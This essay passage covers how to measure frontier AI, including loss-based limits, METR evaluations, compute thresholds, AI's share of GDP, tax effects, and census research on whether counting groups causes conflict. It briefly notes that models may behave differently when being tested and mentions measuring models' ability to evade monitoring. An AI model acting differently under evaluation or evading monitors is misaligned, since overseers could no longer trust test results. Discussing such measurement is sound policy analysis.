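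In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on December 4 with the company's own loss curve and three objections. According to the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), he objected that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, that developers can shift the figure by training or testing a model differently, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Four OpenAI models illustrate the first objection.

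| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. These scores come from Anthropic's adaptation of Epoch's index. The adaptation relies mostly on internal tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones (see the reference page *Epoch AI*).

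The objection is decisive against a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had already asked for other measurements beside it. Kaplan also regards loss as an excellent research tool and wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise argues that AI's share of the work of building new models and people's ability to monitor the results deserve at least as much attention as the usual scores.

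Even with a shared measure, the companies could not yet use a common number, because each calculates loss on its own code. Outsiders can therefore compare how fast the curves fall but not how low they are.

### No test, or a private one

A measurement can lapse because nobody carries it out. In May 2026, METR's list of time horizons had no entry for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR has limited staff, a typical evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and it warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models. There is no sign that METR wanted to hide anything, but a government office could deliberately leave models unmeasured by never hiring enough evaluators, and the gap would look like a backlog. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, so even a timely test can give a wrong result.

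A company can also measure something carefully and keep the result to itself. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its broadest conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions and whether they affected its findings, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing.

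Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because METR reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. A regulator that copied METR's broad conclusions into an official table would hide that uncertainty. Anthropic's commercial worry was also reasonable. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's losses would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but published them because shared safety measures seemed more urgent. Anthropic released its own loss curve less than two weeks later, so disclosure by one company can lead another to disclose. Until companies do so, rivals may misjudge each other's strength, which is a familiar cause of conflict.

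Anthropic had already voluntarily published some measurements. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee Anthropic's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It also announced plans to give outside evaluators access to comparable internal data.

### A threshold that stays where it is

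Legislators who write compute thresholds are worried about what a model can do, but they use compute as a proxy because it is easier to calculate. The proxy gets worse as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after three years a model just under a fixed threshold would match one that would have needed 27 times as much compute at the start.

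*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated, from models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. The table applies these estimates to a model just under the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

| Time for the compute needed to halve | Fall in one year | Fall in three years | Compute once needed to match the model |
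|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 6 times | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 23 times | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 147 times | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |

On the middle estimate, a model that falls outside the European rules after three years could perform as well as one that once needed more than twice the compute of California's threshold. Efficiency may now be improving faster than any estimate based on models up to 2023. OpenAI reports that the fall in its models' loss accelerated steeply during 2026, and Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who attributes a very large part of the recent speed-up in AI research to more efficient use of compute. Loss can't directly replace the rates in the table, though, because a developer can also lower it by using more compute.

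The leading companies' newest models will probably stay above the threshold, since those companies keep using more compute. The threshold fails first for smaller developers and cheaper models, which can reach a dangerous ability a few years after the leaders without ever coming under the rules.

Lawmakers foresaw part of this. The European Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and can designate a model below it that is just as capable as those above it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. Someone who wanted to keep more AI systems outside the rules could leave the threshold unchanged. The Commission could keep publishing an accurate list of every model above 10²⁵ operations, but each year more unlisted models would be as capable as models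 listed earlier.

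## AI's share of production, and the taxes and transfers that could depend on it

Regulators can test a single model, but no test shows how much of an economy's output AI systems produce. Most published figures measure investment in AI or the sales of AI companies. Both can differ greatly from the amount of work AI does in the rest of the economy.

### Investment, sales and work done

Suppose an accounting firm charges its clients $1 million a year for tax returns, and an AI system starts to prepare 60% of them. The $50,000 a year that the firm pays for the system counts as AI industry sales, and the $200,000 that the AI company spends on chips to serve customers like this one counts as AI investment. AI's share of the firm's production could be as high as 60%, or $600,000. It could also be much lower, because people still find the clients, check the returns and answer for mistakes, and no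 accounting rule determines how to divide the fees between their work and the AI's.

Investment attracts the most attention because it is so large. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that American data centres will require investment averaging 3.6% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year) from 2025 to 2032. That would be a larger share of the economy than investment in the railway or electrification booms. Five big technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, made over $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, more than four times their 2020 total. But Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, warn that such totals include spending unrelated to AI and miss some of the data centres that companies lease.

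Little of this investment becomes American output. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the data centre boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the investment is spent on imports. If a company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and then subtract it as an import. Including the effect of the stock market boom brings the estimate to 0.6%. Furman leaves out anything people produce by using AI.

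### Why national accounts scatter AI

National accounts spread AI across many categories because statisticians classify businesses by their main activity and products by type. In Britain, for example, the figures for digital infrastructure exclude a property company's spending on its data centre because the company counts as a real estate business, according to The Next Web's *UK digital infrastructure investment hit £11.2bn in 2025*.

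Some of the categories are detailed and others are broad. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, point out that the American tables distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but have one category for all engineering services. The three economists work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates American GDP.

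BEA measures other activities that are spread across industries with a *satellite account*, a separate set of tables that covers one part of the economy and follows the same rules as GDP. Its staff choose the relevant product categories, estimate how much of each belongs in the account, and add up the output and jobs by industry. If a category contained $500 billion of software and BEA estimated from company reports that 8% of it was AI, the account would include $40 billion. BEA has used this method to estimate that the marine economy made up 1.8% of GDP in 2022 and the digital economy 10%.

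AI's measured share of production depends on what statisticians include. Highfill and colleagues say there is an argument for counting data centre construction as AI production. They would also need outside data, some of it sold by private firms, to separate AI from everything else, and they expect new government surveys to take many years. The National Science Foundation asked companies about AI research in a 2019 survey, and 2,590 reported spending money on it, but the foundation has not asked consistently since.

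Even a complete satellite account of this kind would measure only the AI industry. It would record the $50,000 the accounting firm paid, but finding out how many of the tax returns AI had prepared would require different data.

### An island of data centres

Korinek and McKelvey avoided the classification problem by starting from electricity use. They took estimates of the power used by American data centres, calculated how many hours of computing it could support with the chips in use, and multiplied those hours by the rental price of each type of chip. This gave $37 billion of AI computing in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. A separate estimate from chip sales was broadly consistent with these figures, after allowing for its worldwide coverage.

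They then imagined that all the data centres and AI laboratories were on an island. The island buys electricity and human labour from the mainland, sells it AI services, and invests in new models. Its GDP, which they call *AI GDP*, is the value of what it produces minus what it buys.

| United States, 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | 109.6 |
| AI services | 164.4 |
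| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour in data centres | −0.4 |
| Labour to build and run AI services | −11.0 |
| **AI GDP** | **250.7** |

The total is similar to the revenue of America's scheduled passenger airlines and is about 0.8% of the country's GDP of roughly $31 trillion. Several of the entries are rough. Almost no data exist on how companies divide computing between training models and running them for users, so Korinek and McKelvey assumed an equal split. They also assumed that AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of computing, and that the labour to provide them costs a tenth as much as computing.

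### How 145% became more than 2,000%

Measured in dollars, AI GDP grew by about 145% in both 2024 and 2025. Much higher growth rates come from adjusting for quality, as statisticians do when a new computer costs the same as an old one but runs twice as fast.

Korinek and McKelvey tracked the lowest price anyone charged for AI services at a given level of test performance. The price per token fell by about 97% a year. Models also used about 2.2 times as many tokens per answer each year, so the price of an answer fell by about 94% and a dollar bought roughly 16 times as much. Spending rose about 2.4-fold, so the quantity of AI services bought rose about 39-fold.

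For training, computing capacity roughly tripled each year and better algorithms made each unit nearly three times as productive, so output rose about ninefold. The average of 39 and 9 is 24, and a 24-fold increase is growth of 2,300%.

This growth rate can't be used to work out AI's share of the economy. At 2023 prices, Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP for 2025 would be worth $31 trillion, about as much as the American economy produced. Nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices. People give AI many minor jobs because it has become so cheap.

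Falling prices also explain most of the difference from the official figures. AI companies supply far more each year but charge far less for each unit, so their revenue grows much more slowly than their output. Similarly, computer chips became vastly more powerful over decades while the industry's share of GDP stayed modest. Businesses also buy much of the AI as an input, and GDP counts inputs only through the value of the final product. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality gains had passed into final products, they would have added about 4 percentage points to American GDP growth in 2025, an estimate they call an upper bound.

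Critics accept that AI is improving quickly but question how much the improvement is worth. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, points out that extra speed and power may matter less to users beyond a certain point, so a 2,000% rise in adjusted output need not mean a 2,000% rise in value. *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It* recommends treating the growth rates as signs of productive capacity and publishing a range of estimates to show how much the results depend on the assumptions. Korinek and McKelvey concede much of this, noting that people often use powerful models for simple tasks.

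Another weakness of the price index is that it follows the cheapest model at each level of performance, and a company that stays with a familiar supplier may never get that price. But because the estimate starts from computing, it includes AI that people use for free.

The dollar figure is more useful for taxes and transfers, because governments collect and spend dollars. The adjusted figure could serve as a warning. Korinek and McKelvey argue that earlier technologies mostly made human workers more productive, so human time limited their effect, while AI might replace the workers. Buyers would then compare AI's price with a wage instead of with the price of last year's model. Prices might stop falling, and capacity that had barely shown up in GDP could appear there suddenly.

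### Official bodies are starting to count

In June BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year. In late November BEA still listed them as planned. The statistics may use the term "super intelligence", because President Trump signed an order on September 29 replacing "artificial intelligence" with that term throughout the executive branch. Arora's description covers data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use, so the figures will probably measure the AI industry and not the work AI does in the rest of the economy.

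Britain is at an earlier stage. In September the Office for National Statistics (ONS) set out its approach in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. A thematic account is much like a satellite account. The office has chosen product categories that are relevant to AI but still has to decide, among other things, how to treat AI used in one country but owned by a company in another. ONS says it can't yet separate data centres' output, or the investment in them, from other activity, although the government has designated them critical national infrastructure.

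Federal Reserve staff have used existing data to track AI's effect on the economy. Soto and colleagues combine spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade, to approximate AI's contribution to GDP growth. They also compare productivity in industries that are more and less exposed to AI, and find that the gap has not clearly widened so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, report that companies producing AI models already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. They think that AI's effect on national productivity has been small, and that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI spread.

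AI can account for a large share of production even if it has little effect on productivity. If AI replaced half the staff at an accounting firm and the firm produced the same tax returns at the same total cost, AI would be doing much more of the work, but output per dollar of all inputs would stay the same. Output per worker would rise, but statisticians would still have to work out whether AI was responsible.

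Brookings proposes an index of how intensively each industry and region uses AI, which would come closer to measuring the work AI does. The index would combine government surveys with usage records from AI providers. Surveys alone are a poor guide because a firm that uses a chatbot once every two weeks and a firm that runs its whole claims department on AI can both report that they use AI.

### Figures that companies keep on themselves

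Companies can observe who does their work more directly than a statistics office can. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic relied on ratings by its own models for the estimate.

The 26% figure is closer to a measure of AI's share of production than an industry's sales are, but it covers one unusual company. Claude leading 26% of the work doesn't mean it produces 26% of the value. A project that Claude leads may depend on a researcher's idea, and Claude may do most of the programming on a project that a person leads. Another company could define "led" differently and report twice the share for the same division of labour.

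A voluntary figure for AI's share of work might become less reliable once money depended on it. If a government taxed companies according to how much of their work AI did, the companies would have a reason to credit more of that work to the people who supervise the AI. A company trying to impress investors would instead have a reason to credit more to AI.

### What happens to taxes on wages

Income and payroll taxes supply much of the revenue of rich countries. When AI replaces paid work, the income moves from workers to the owners of the AI or of the firms that use it, and governments often tax that income at a lower rate. If wages are taxed at 30% and profits at 15%, for example, every 100 units of income that move from wages to profits reduce tax revenue by 15 units.

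| | Wages | Profits | Tax on wages | Tax on profits | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 600 | 400 | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| AI moves 100 from wages to profits | 500 | 500 | 150 | 75 | 225 |
| The same move, with output up 10% | 500 | 600 | 150 | 90 | 240 |

Growth restores total revenue in the last row. But a pension system funded only by the wage tax would still have lost a sixth of its income, and the government would have to move money to it from elsewhere.

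Anthropic has modelled a larger shift, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026). In the company's most extreme case for 2030, capital receives a larger share of output than workers do, and GDP is $44.4 trillion, compared with $34.1 trillion in the modest case. The government would then have much more income to tax, if it could collect the tax.

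Korinek and McKelvey warn that a finance ministry using conventional data for ten-year projections will underestimate the risk to wage taxes. It would also struggle to design a replacement, because nobody can calculate what a tax on AI services or computing would raise without knowing how much of either there is.

Refusing to publish AI's share of production would not keep these allocations fixed. Lebanon's allocation of parliamentary seats stays the same when the population changes, but wage-tax receipts fall as soon as wages do. The finance ministry would notice the shortfall but, without the figure, would find it harder to tell whether AI, a recession or an ageing workforce had caused it.

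*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence as institutions come to need them less. It suggests recording AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the two categories between which economists now mainly divide income. Capital's share rises when a landlord raises an office's rent and its workers' pay falls, and it also rises when an AI system replaces some of the workers. A separate category would distinguish the two cases.

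Measuring AI's share of production would require a rule for how much income to attribute to AI, because that income still goes to people and companies that own capital. The rule could count everything a data centre earns as AI income, or first subtract a normal return on the building and chips. Korinek and McKelvey's island is one possible rule, but it covers only what AI companies make and sell. If an accounting firm kept its fees unchanged and saved $500,000 in wages by spending $50,000 on AI, the remaining $450,000 would go to the firm's owners as ordinary profit. The island rule would leave out that profit, and so would a tax on AI companies.

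### Payments that start at a stated share

A legislature could promise every citizen a dividend once AI passed 2% of national output. The payment would be due if the legislature counted AI investment, which Van Nieuwerburgh projects will average 3.6%, but not if it counted AI GDP, which was 0.8% in 2025. If it meant the share of work that AI does, no official could say whether the payment was due. Disputes over the definition would then be about money, much as the dispute over including emigrants in Lebanon's 1932 census was about seats. A revision that credited more AI output to one country could also strengthen its claim to votes at the International Monetary Fund.

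The best-known pledge of this type depends instead on a company's profits as a share of world output. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In their illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of those above 10%.

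Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company makes a profit of $2.4 trillion, or 2% of that output. The company owes nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion and $240 billion on the remaining $1.2 trillion, for a total of about $251 billion. By comparison, Korinek and McKelvey put the sales of all AI services in the United States at $164 billion in 2025, before subtracting most costs.

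This pledge could take effect even if nobody measured AI's share of production, because company accounts record profits and statisticians already estimate world output. But if competition kept AI cheap, or a thousand companies shared the profits, AI could do most of the world's work without any one company's profits reaching 0.1% of world output, and the pledge would not take effect. A government that tracked only windfall profits could fail to notice how much of the work AI was doing.

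### From 0.8% to 20%

AI's share of production can look negligible and still become large within one or two legislative terms. The table starts from the AI GDP figure of 0.8% of the American economy and calculates the share at different growth rates, without forecasting which rate will occur.

| Year | AI grows 140% a year, whole economy 5% | AI grows 140% a year, rest of the economy 5% | AI grows 50% a year, whole economy 5% |
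|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 21.8% | 18.0% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 33.5% | 4.8% |

The left-hand calculation multiplies AI's share by 2.4 and divides it by 1.05 each year, so the share passes 20% in the fourth year. These growth rates are close to recent ones, all in current dollars. AI GDP grew about 145% in 2025, and BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts the whole economy's growth at an annual rate of 6.2%.

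These growth rates could not continue together for long, because by the sixth year AI would make up more than 100% of the economy. Even in the fourth year, the rest of the economy would have to shrink by about 9% to keep total growth at 5%. If the rest of the economy kept growing at 5% instead, as in the middle column, AI's share would pass 20% a year later. If AI's growth slowed to 50% a year, its share would take ten years to pass 20%.

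A legislature that checked AI's share of the economy every five years could therefore find it at 5% or at 50%. With annual figures, it could tell the fastest path from the slowest by the second year, when the share would be 4.2% on the fastest path and 1.6% on the slowest.

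## What not counting could buy, and what studies of censuses found

With annual figures, legislators and the public would see early how fast AI's share of production was growing, and some people would use the figures to demand a different division of power or money. A government has four serious reasons to avoid that argument, though each depends on conditions that may not hold for AI.

### A figure to rally around

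People who want a larger share usually have to demand the same thing at the same time. Suppose ten trade unions want a tax on AI, and each will strike only if at least six others strike for the same rate. If the statistics office reports that AI does 10% of the country's work, all ten can base their demand on that figure. Without a report, three unions might believe a consultant's estimate of 4%, four might believe a newspaper's 12%, and three might believe a think tank's 25%. They would then demand different rates, none supported by seven unions, so no union would strike.

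An official figure can also unsettle people who were content with a guess. In *A Dangerous Census*, Nilsen, Dalen and Jesnes (2014) warned that the results of Myanmar's census contradicted what people had assumed and might increase conflict before the 2015 elections.

But in the example of the strike, not counting AI protects whoever would have paid the tax. Millions of workers need something public to organise around, whereas a handful of AI companies can agree on a position in one meeting. Leaving AI uncounted could therefore weaken the workers whose position it was meant to preserve. They might still manage to organise, because the unions could agree to use the consultant's estimate, just as Lebanese politicians already campaign on much less reliable figures.

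### Insurance against losing

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that accurate public information can leave everyone worse off, because it can make insurance impossible. Suppose the AI industry will bring 100 units of tax revenue to one of two countries, each with an even chance. Each extra unit is worth less to a country than the one before, so let an amount's value be its square root, which makes 100 units worth 10 and 25 units worth 5.

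If the countries agree now to share equally, each is certain to get 50 units, which have a value of 7.07. If a forecaster names the winner before they sign, the winner has no reason to share. Before the announcement, each country then has an even chance of getting a value of 10 or 0, which averages 5. A guaranteed 25 units would also have a value of 5, so the announcement leaves each country as badly off, on average, as losing half of its 50 units.

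Real statistics rarely settle a question so completely. Suppose the forecaster is right only 80% of the time. Without a deal, the favoured country has an 80% chance of 100 units, worth 8 on average, so it will refuse anything less than 64 units. The other country's 20% chance is worth 2, so it will accept as little as 4 units. Both countries prefer any split that gives the favoured country between 64 and 96 units to no deal.

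| Reliability of the forecast | Splits both countries accept (favourite's units) | Can they still share equally? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 to 75 | Yes |
| 60% | 36 to 84 | Yes |
| 70% | 49 to 91 | Yes, barely |
| 80% | 64 to 96 | No |
| 90% | 81 to 99 | No |
| 100% | 100 | No |

Equal sharing remains possible until the forecast is about 71% reliable. Beyond that, the countries can still partly insure each other, but the country the forecast favours will insist on more than half. An imprecise figure might therefore do little harm, and the main threat from a precise one would be to fixed shares. The countries could also sign a binding agreement before publishing the forecast, which would leave neither worse off. The windfall pledge relies on the same idea, because companies would make it before anyone knew which of them would earn the extraordinary profits.

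Hirshleifer's effect is the best argument for not counting, but it requires both sides to be equally ignorant. A country that privately knew it would win would refuse to share revenue equally, even if no one published a forecast. If it knew it would lose, it would sign at once, and the other country would be giving away revenue without getting any insurance in return.

An official body can't make both sides ignorant by publishing nothing. In *The Choice of (Selective) Ignorance*, Zanger-Tishler (2022) found that between 1948 and 1964 Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics had ethnic breakdowns that it did not publish, including some that would have helped to expose inequality. With AI, the companies that run the models would usually be the better-informed side, as the state was in Israel.

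### Categories that harden

Counting people by group can strengthen the groups. Kertzer and Arel argue in *Censuses, identity formation, and the struggle for political power* that identities were much more fluid before modern states began to classify their populations, and that people often thought of themselves simply as being from a place. A census assigns each person to one category, which encourages people to see their society as a set of separate groups. Lieberman and Singh (2012) predict that official categories will make identities more important in politics even when a government adopts the categories to accommodate minorities.

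In its 1979 census, Kenya's government merged several small, related peoples into one large category, the Kalenjin. The new president, Daniel arap Moi, belonged to one of these peoples, the Tugen, and so moved from a small ethnic group to a large one. *To count or not to count?* (Balaton-Chrimes and Cooley, 2022) describes this as perhaps the best-known case of leaders constructing an ethnic identity to increase a group's size.

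Such categories are hard to escape. Before Kenya's 2009 census, campaigners won the right to answer "Kenyan" instead of naming a tribe. About 610,000 of the country's 38.6 million people did so that year, but only 183,000 did in 2019.

A statistics office might have a similar effect if it published the number of "digital residents" beside the number of human ones. The table would present millions of copies of a few models as one population with a size and a growth rate, before anyone had established whether they had interests. Politicians could then campaign for or against them as a bloc.

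But lawmakers can harden a category without counting its members. Idaho and Utah put AI in its own legal class without counting the systems. Ethnic categories also harden partly because people adopt them, vote by them and teach them to their children. Future AI systems might learn from public documents to see themselves as a group, but that is speculation. The argument gives some reason not to take a census of digital minds, but much less reason not to measure AI's share of production, because that does not sort anyone into groups.

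### Racing for a bigger number

When a figure brings rewards, people try to raise it. *Consociationalism and the politics of the census in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (Cooley, 2020) describes how campaigners before Bosnia's 2013 census told Bosniaks, a mostly Muslim ethnic group, how to answer the questions on ethnicity, religion and language. They also urged refugees abroad to come back and be counted, even those who did not meet the law's definition of usual residents.

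Governments could behave similarly if an international body ranked countries by AI's share of their production. A minister might subsidise automation to improve the country's rank, even if the subsidy made most citizens worse off. Without the ranking, the minister would have one less reason to subsidise it.

Most of the other reasons to race would remain. AI companies compete for customers, investors and military contracts, and they compare their models using their own tests. Competitors who can't see each other's progress may even go faster, since the other might be ahead. A published figure can also help slow a race, as it would under OpenAI's proposed limits on AI.

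### Censuses and armed conflict

Political scientists have compared countries that count ethnic or religious groups with countries that do not. Strand and Urdal (2014), in *Hear nothing, see nothing, say nothing*, asked whether a state can reduce the risk of armed conflict by refusing to collect or publish data on its ethnic make-up. They reasoned that a change in the balance between groups can threaten the existing distribution of power only if a census records it and the government publishes the results. They expected the danger to be greatest in semi-democracies, where elections matter but political institutions are weak and inconsistent.

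Researchers followed many countries over time and compared the risk of low-intensity armed conflict where governments did and did not publish census data on identity. Publication was associated with a lower risk in countries with stable institutions and a higher risk in countries with unstable ones. This gives some support for withholding the data where institutions are unstable, but none where they are stable.

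Lieberman and Singh (2017), in *Census Enumeration and Group Conflict*, reached a less conditional result. They collected more than a thousand census questionnaires from over 150 countries and recorded whether each asked about race, religion, language, caste, tribe or a similar category. They compared this information with several records of ethnic conflict. Their data for 1946 to 2005 covered 6,638 *country-years* (one country observed for one year), and a new ethnic war began in 1.6% of them.

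The odds of a new ethnic war were between 2.1 and 2.9 times as high where the census asked such a question, depending on how the statistical model allowed for each country's existing diversity. For two broader measures of ethnic violence, the odds were between 3 and 9 times as high. The associations remained when Lieberman and Singh dropped countries, and then regions, from the data one at a time.

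The risk of war in any one year was still small. In nearly three-quarters of the country-years, the government asked the question. If asking multiplied the yearly risk by 2.5, it would raise that risk from about 0.8% to about 1.9%. The chance of at least one new war over twenty years would rise from about 14% to about 32%. If asking caused the difference, a government would have good reason to drop the question.

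The two studies measure different things. Kenya's 1999 census asked people their tribe, but the government withheld the answers. Lieberman and Singh's data come from questionnaires, so Kenya belongs with the countries that count, but a comparison of what governments publish would group it with those that don't. A government that wants to avoid hardening categories would have to stop asking the question, while one that only wants to deny politicians a figure could ask and keep the answers secret.

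### Governments choose whether to count

Neither study could assign censuses at random, so countries that hold them may differ from the others in ways that also affect conflict. Suppose 50 calm countries each have a 1% yearly risk of war, 50 tense ones each have a 4% risk, and a census changes neither risk. If most of the calm governments dare to hold a census and most of the tense ones don't, the countries with censuses will have a lower average risk of war even though the censuses did nothing to reduce it.

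| | Calm countries | Tense countries | Average yearly risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government counts | 40 | 10 | 1.6% |
| Government does not count | 10 | 40 | 3.4% |

Even if counting had no effect, it would seem to halve the risk if calm countries counted more often, and to double it if tense countries did, perhaps because rival groups demanded a count. The pattern that Strand and Urdal found under stable institutions may have arisen partly because confident governments felt safe enough to publish.

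Lieberman and Singh call this a chicken-and-egg problem. In reply, they cite an ethnographic map of late nineteenth-century Africa that shows more than 1,000 ethnic groups. Every present-day country on it except Lesotho and Swaziland was diverse, yet later researchers found several where ethnicity played no part in politics. Diversity alone therefore doesn't explain which groups become political, and official categories may be part of the explanation. But a government may also have avoided asking about ethnicity because it already mattered little.

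One way to reduce the problem is to compare each country with itself before and after it starts counting. Lieberman and Singh did this for the number of groups that matter in politics. The association disappeared when they included Russia, the Soviet Union and China. They blame these three cases, which had far more groups than any others, and leave them out of their main estimates. They may be right, but the association then appears in the most demanding comparison only if those cases are excluded.

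A later study of former colonies points to a different cause. Lange, Jeong and Amasyali (2021), in *The colonial origins of ethnic warfare*, examined 50 countries that gained independence from Britain or France after 1945, in which 63 ethnic civil wars began by 2010. They recorded how many types of category the colonial censuses had used, such as religion, language and tribe, and whether the colonial power had given some communities their own seats, electorates or assemblies.

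The number of census categories had no clear relationship with later war. A typical increase in the number of categories was associated with estimated odds of war 0.65 to 0.88 times as high, but the uncertainty ranged from a large decrease to a moderate increase. Special representation was strongly associated with war, with odds 2.8 to 4.6 times as high. The difference was greatest at independence, when the odds were an estimated 17 or so times as high, and it faded over the following decades.

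This suggests that a fixed share for particular groups can be more dangerous than the count it is based on. In that case, a government that stopped counting to preserve the share would be preserving the larger risk. The finding doesn't refute Lieberman and Singh, who looked at more countries and also at censuses after independence. Colonial rulers also chose where to reserve seats, and Lange and colleagues warn that they found a correlation and did not establish a cause. Not every division of power by community was dangerous in their data, since British colonies that let traditional authorities run local courts and administration tended to have fewer ethnic wars.

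### What depends on the result

Cooley compared Bosnia and Northern Ireland, where communities share power, and interviewed officials, politicians and campaigners in both. Bosnia's constitution names three peoples, Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats, and reserves positions for each. Political scientists call this a *corporate* design. Northern Ireland has a mostly *liberal* design, in which voters decide which parties share power and no group has a quota of seats.

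Bosnian politicians fought over the census for years. In Republika Srpska, where Serbs make up about four-fifths of the population, Serbs held eight ministries, Bosniaks five and Croats three. That split was based on the 1991 census, taken before a war drove many Bosniaks and Croats out. The main Serb party wanted a new census as early as 2005, to show that Serbs were the majority there. Croat parties feared that a count would reveal how many Croats had left the country, and Bosniak parties feared it would confirm Bosniak population losses in Republika Srpska.

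Each group could block the law. In 2010 the Serb party refused to support a draft because it would have kept the 1991 shares whatever the new census found. The parties compromised in 2012. Civil society activists then objected to the draft questionnaire, whose layout seemed to steer respondents towards choosing one of the three peoples and the matching religion and language. By the time counting began in October 2013, the census resembled an election campaign.

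Northern Ireland's politicians paid much less attention to the census. The Assembly approved the 2011 census with little debate, statisticians added a new question on national identity without much interference, and politicians mostly did not tell people how to answer. The exception concerns Irish unity, because the one important rule that depends on a majority requires the British government to call a referendum on unity if most voters seem likely to support it. People therefore look to the numbers of Catholics and Protestants for a hint of the outcome. One nationalist politician, Mitchel McLaughlin, proposed asking the constitutional question on the census form.

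Cooley concludes that quotas, rather than power-sharing in general, encourage groups to fight over a census. The study compares only two cases, so other differences could also explain the contrast. For example, Ireland's census has asked about religion since 1861, while Bosnia's 2013 census was the first to include "Bosniak" as an ethnic category, which gave campaigners a new category to establish.

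Unlike Bosnia, Kenya has no ethnic quotas for parliament, but its largest ethnic groups compete to control a powerful central government. In 2000 a newspaper obtained the ethnic results of the 1999 census and reported that the Luo, with 3.1 million people, had fallen from the third-largest group to the fourth, behind the Kalenjin, with 3.5 million. The leak caused such outrage that the government delayed the whole census report, not just the ethnic results, for over a year, and the final version did not mention tribe.

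Withholding ethnic figures was not enough to prevent violence in Kenya. Violence after the December 2007 election killed more than 1,000 people and displaced more than 660,000, at a time when the newest official ethnic figures were eighteen years old. Nobody can tell from one country whether newer figures would have reduced the violence or made it worse.

In 2009 the government published national figures again and expanded the list from about 40 groups to more than 110. Small groups such as the Nubians, descendants of soldiers whom the British had brought to Kenya, had much to gain from being listed. Listing recognised them as a people of Kenya and gave them a basis for claiming land, seats or development money, though many of the benefits that a new constitution promised to minorities have yet to arrive. The 17 small groups that Balaton-Chrimes and Cooley list made up less than 1% of the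 population in 2019, so the largest groups had little reason to object.

Balaton-Chrimes and Cooley argue that there is no general answer to whether a country should count ethnic groups, because the same count can intensify a contest between large groups and protect small ones. They also report that Lieberman and Singh caution against basing policy on the link between counting and war, since counting may help a government reduce severe inequality.

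### From ethnic groups to AI

The statistical studies measured outbreaks of violence. They did not test whether a group kept its share of power, or whether it deserved to. If people gradually lost authority to AI systems or their owners without fighting, such a study would record only peace. The results therefore offer some evidence about whether counting AI might provoke conflict, but almost no evidence about whether leaving it uncounted would preserve human arrangements.

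The largest difference between counting people and counting AI is how fast their shares of the population can change. Suppose a group makes up 40% of a population and grows 2% a year faster than the rest. After ten years without a census it will make up about 45%, and it will need about ten more years to reach half. If the group instead consists of AI instances whose number doubles every year while the human population stays the same, it will reach half in seven months and 99.9% in ten years. A government that postpones a census of people can usually correct its mistake later with modest changes, but if it stopped counting AI for as long, modest changes might no longer be enough.

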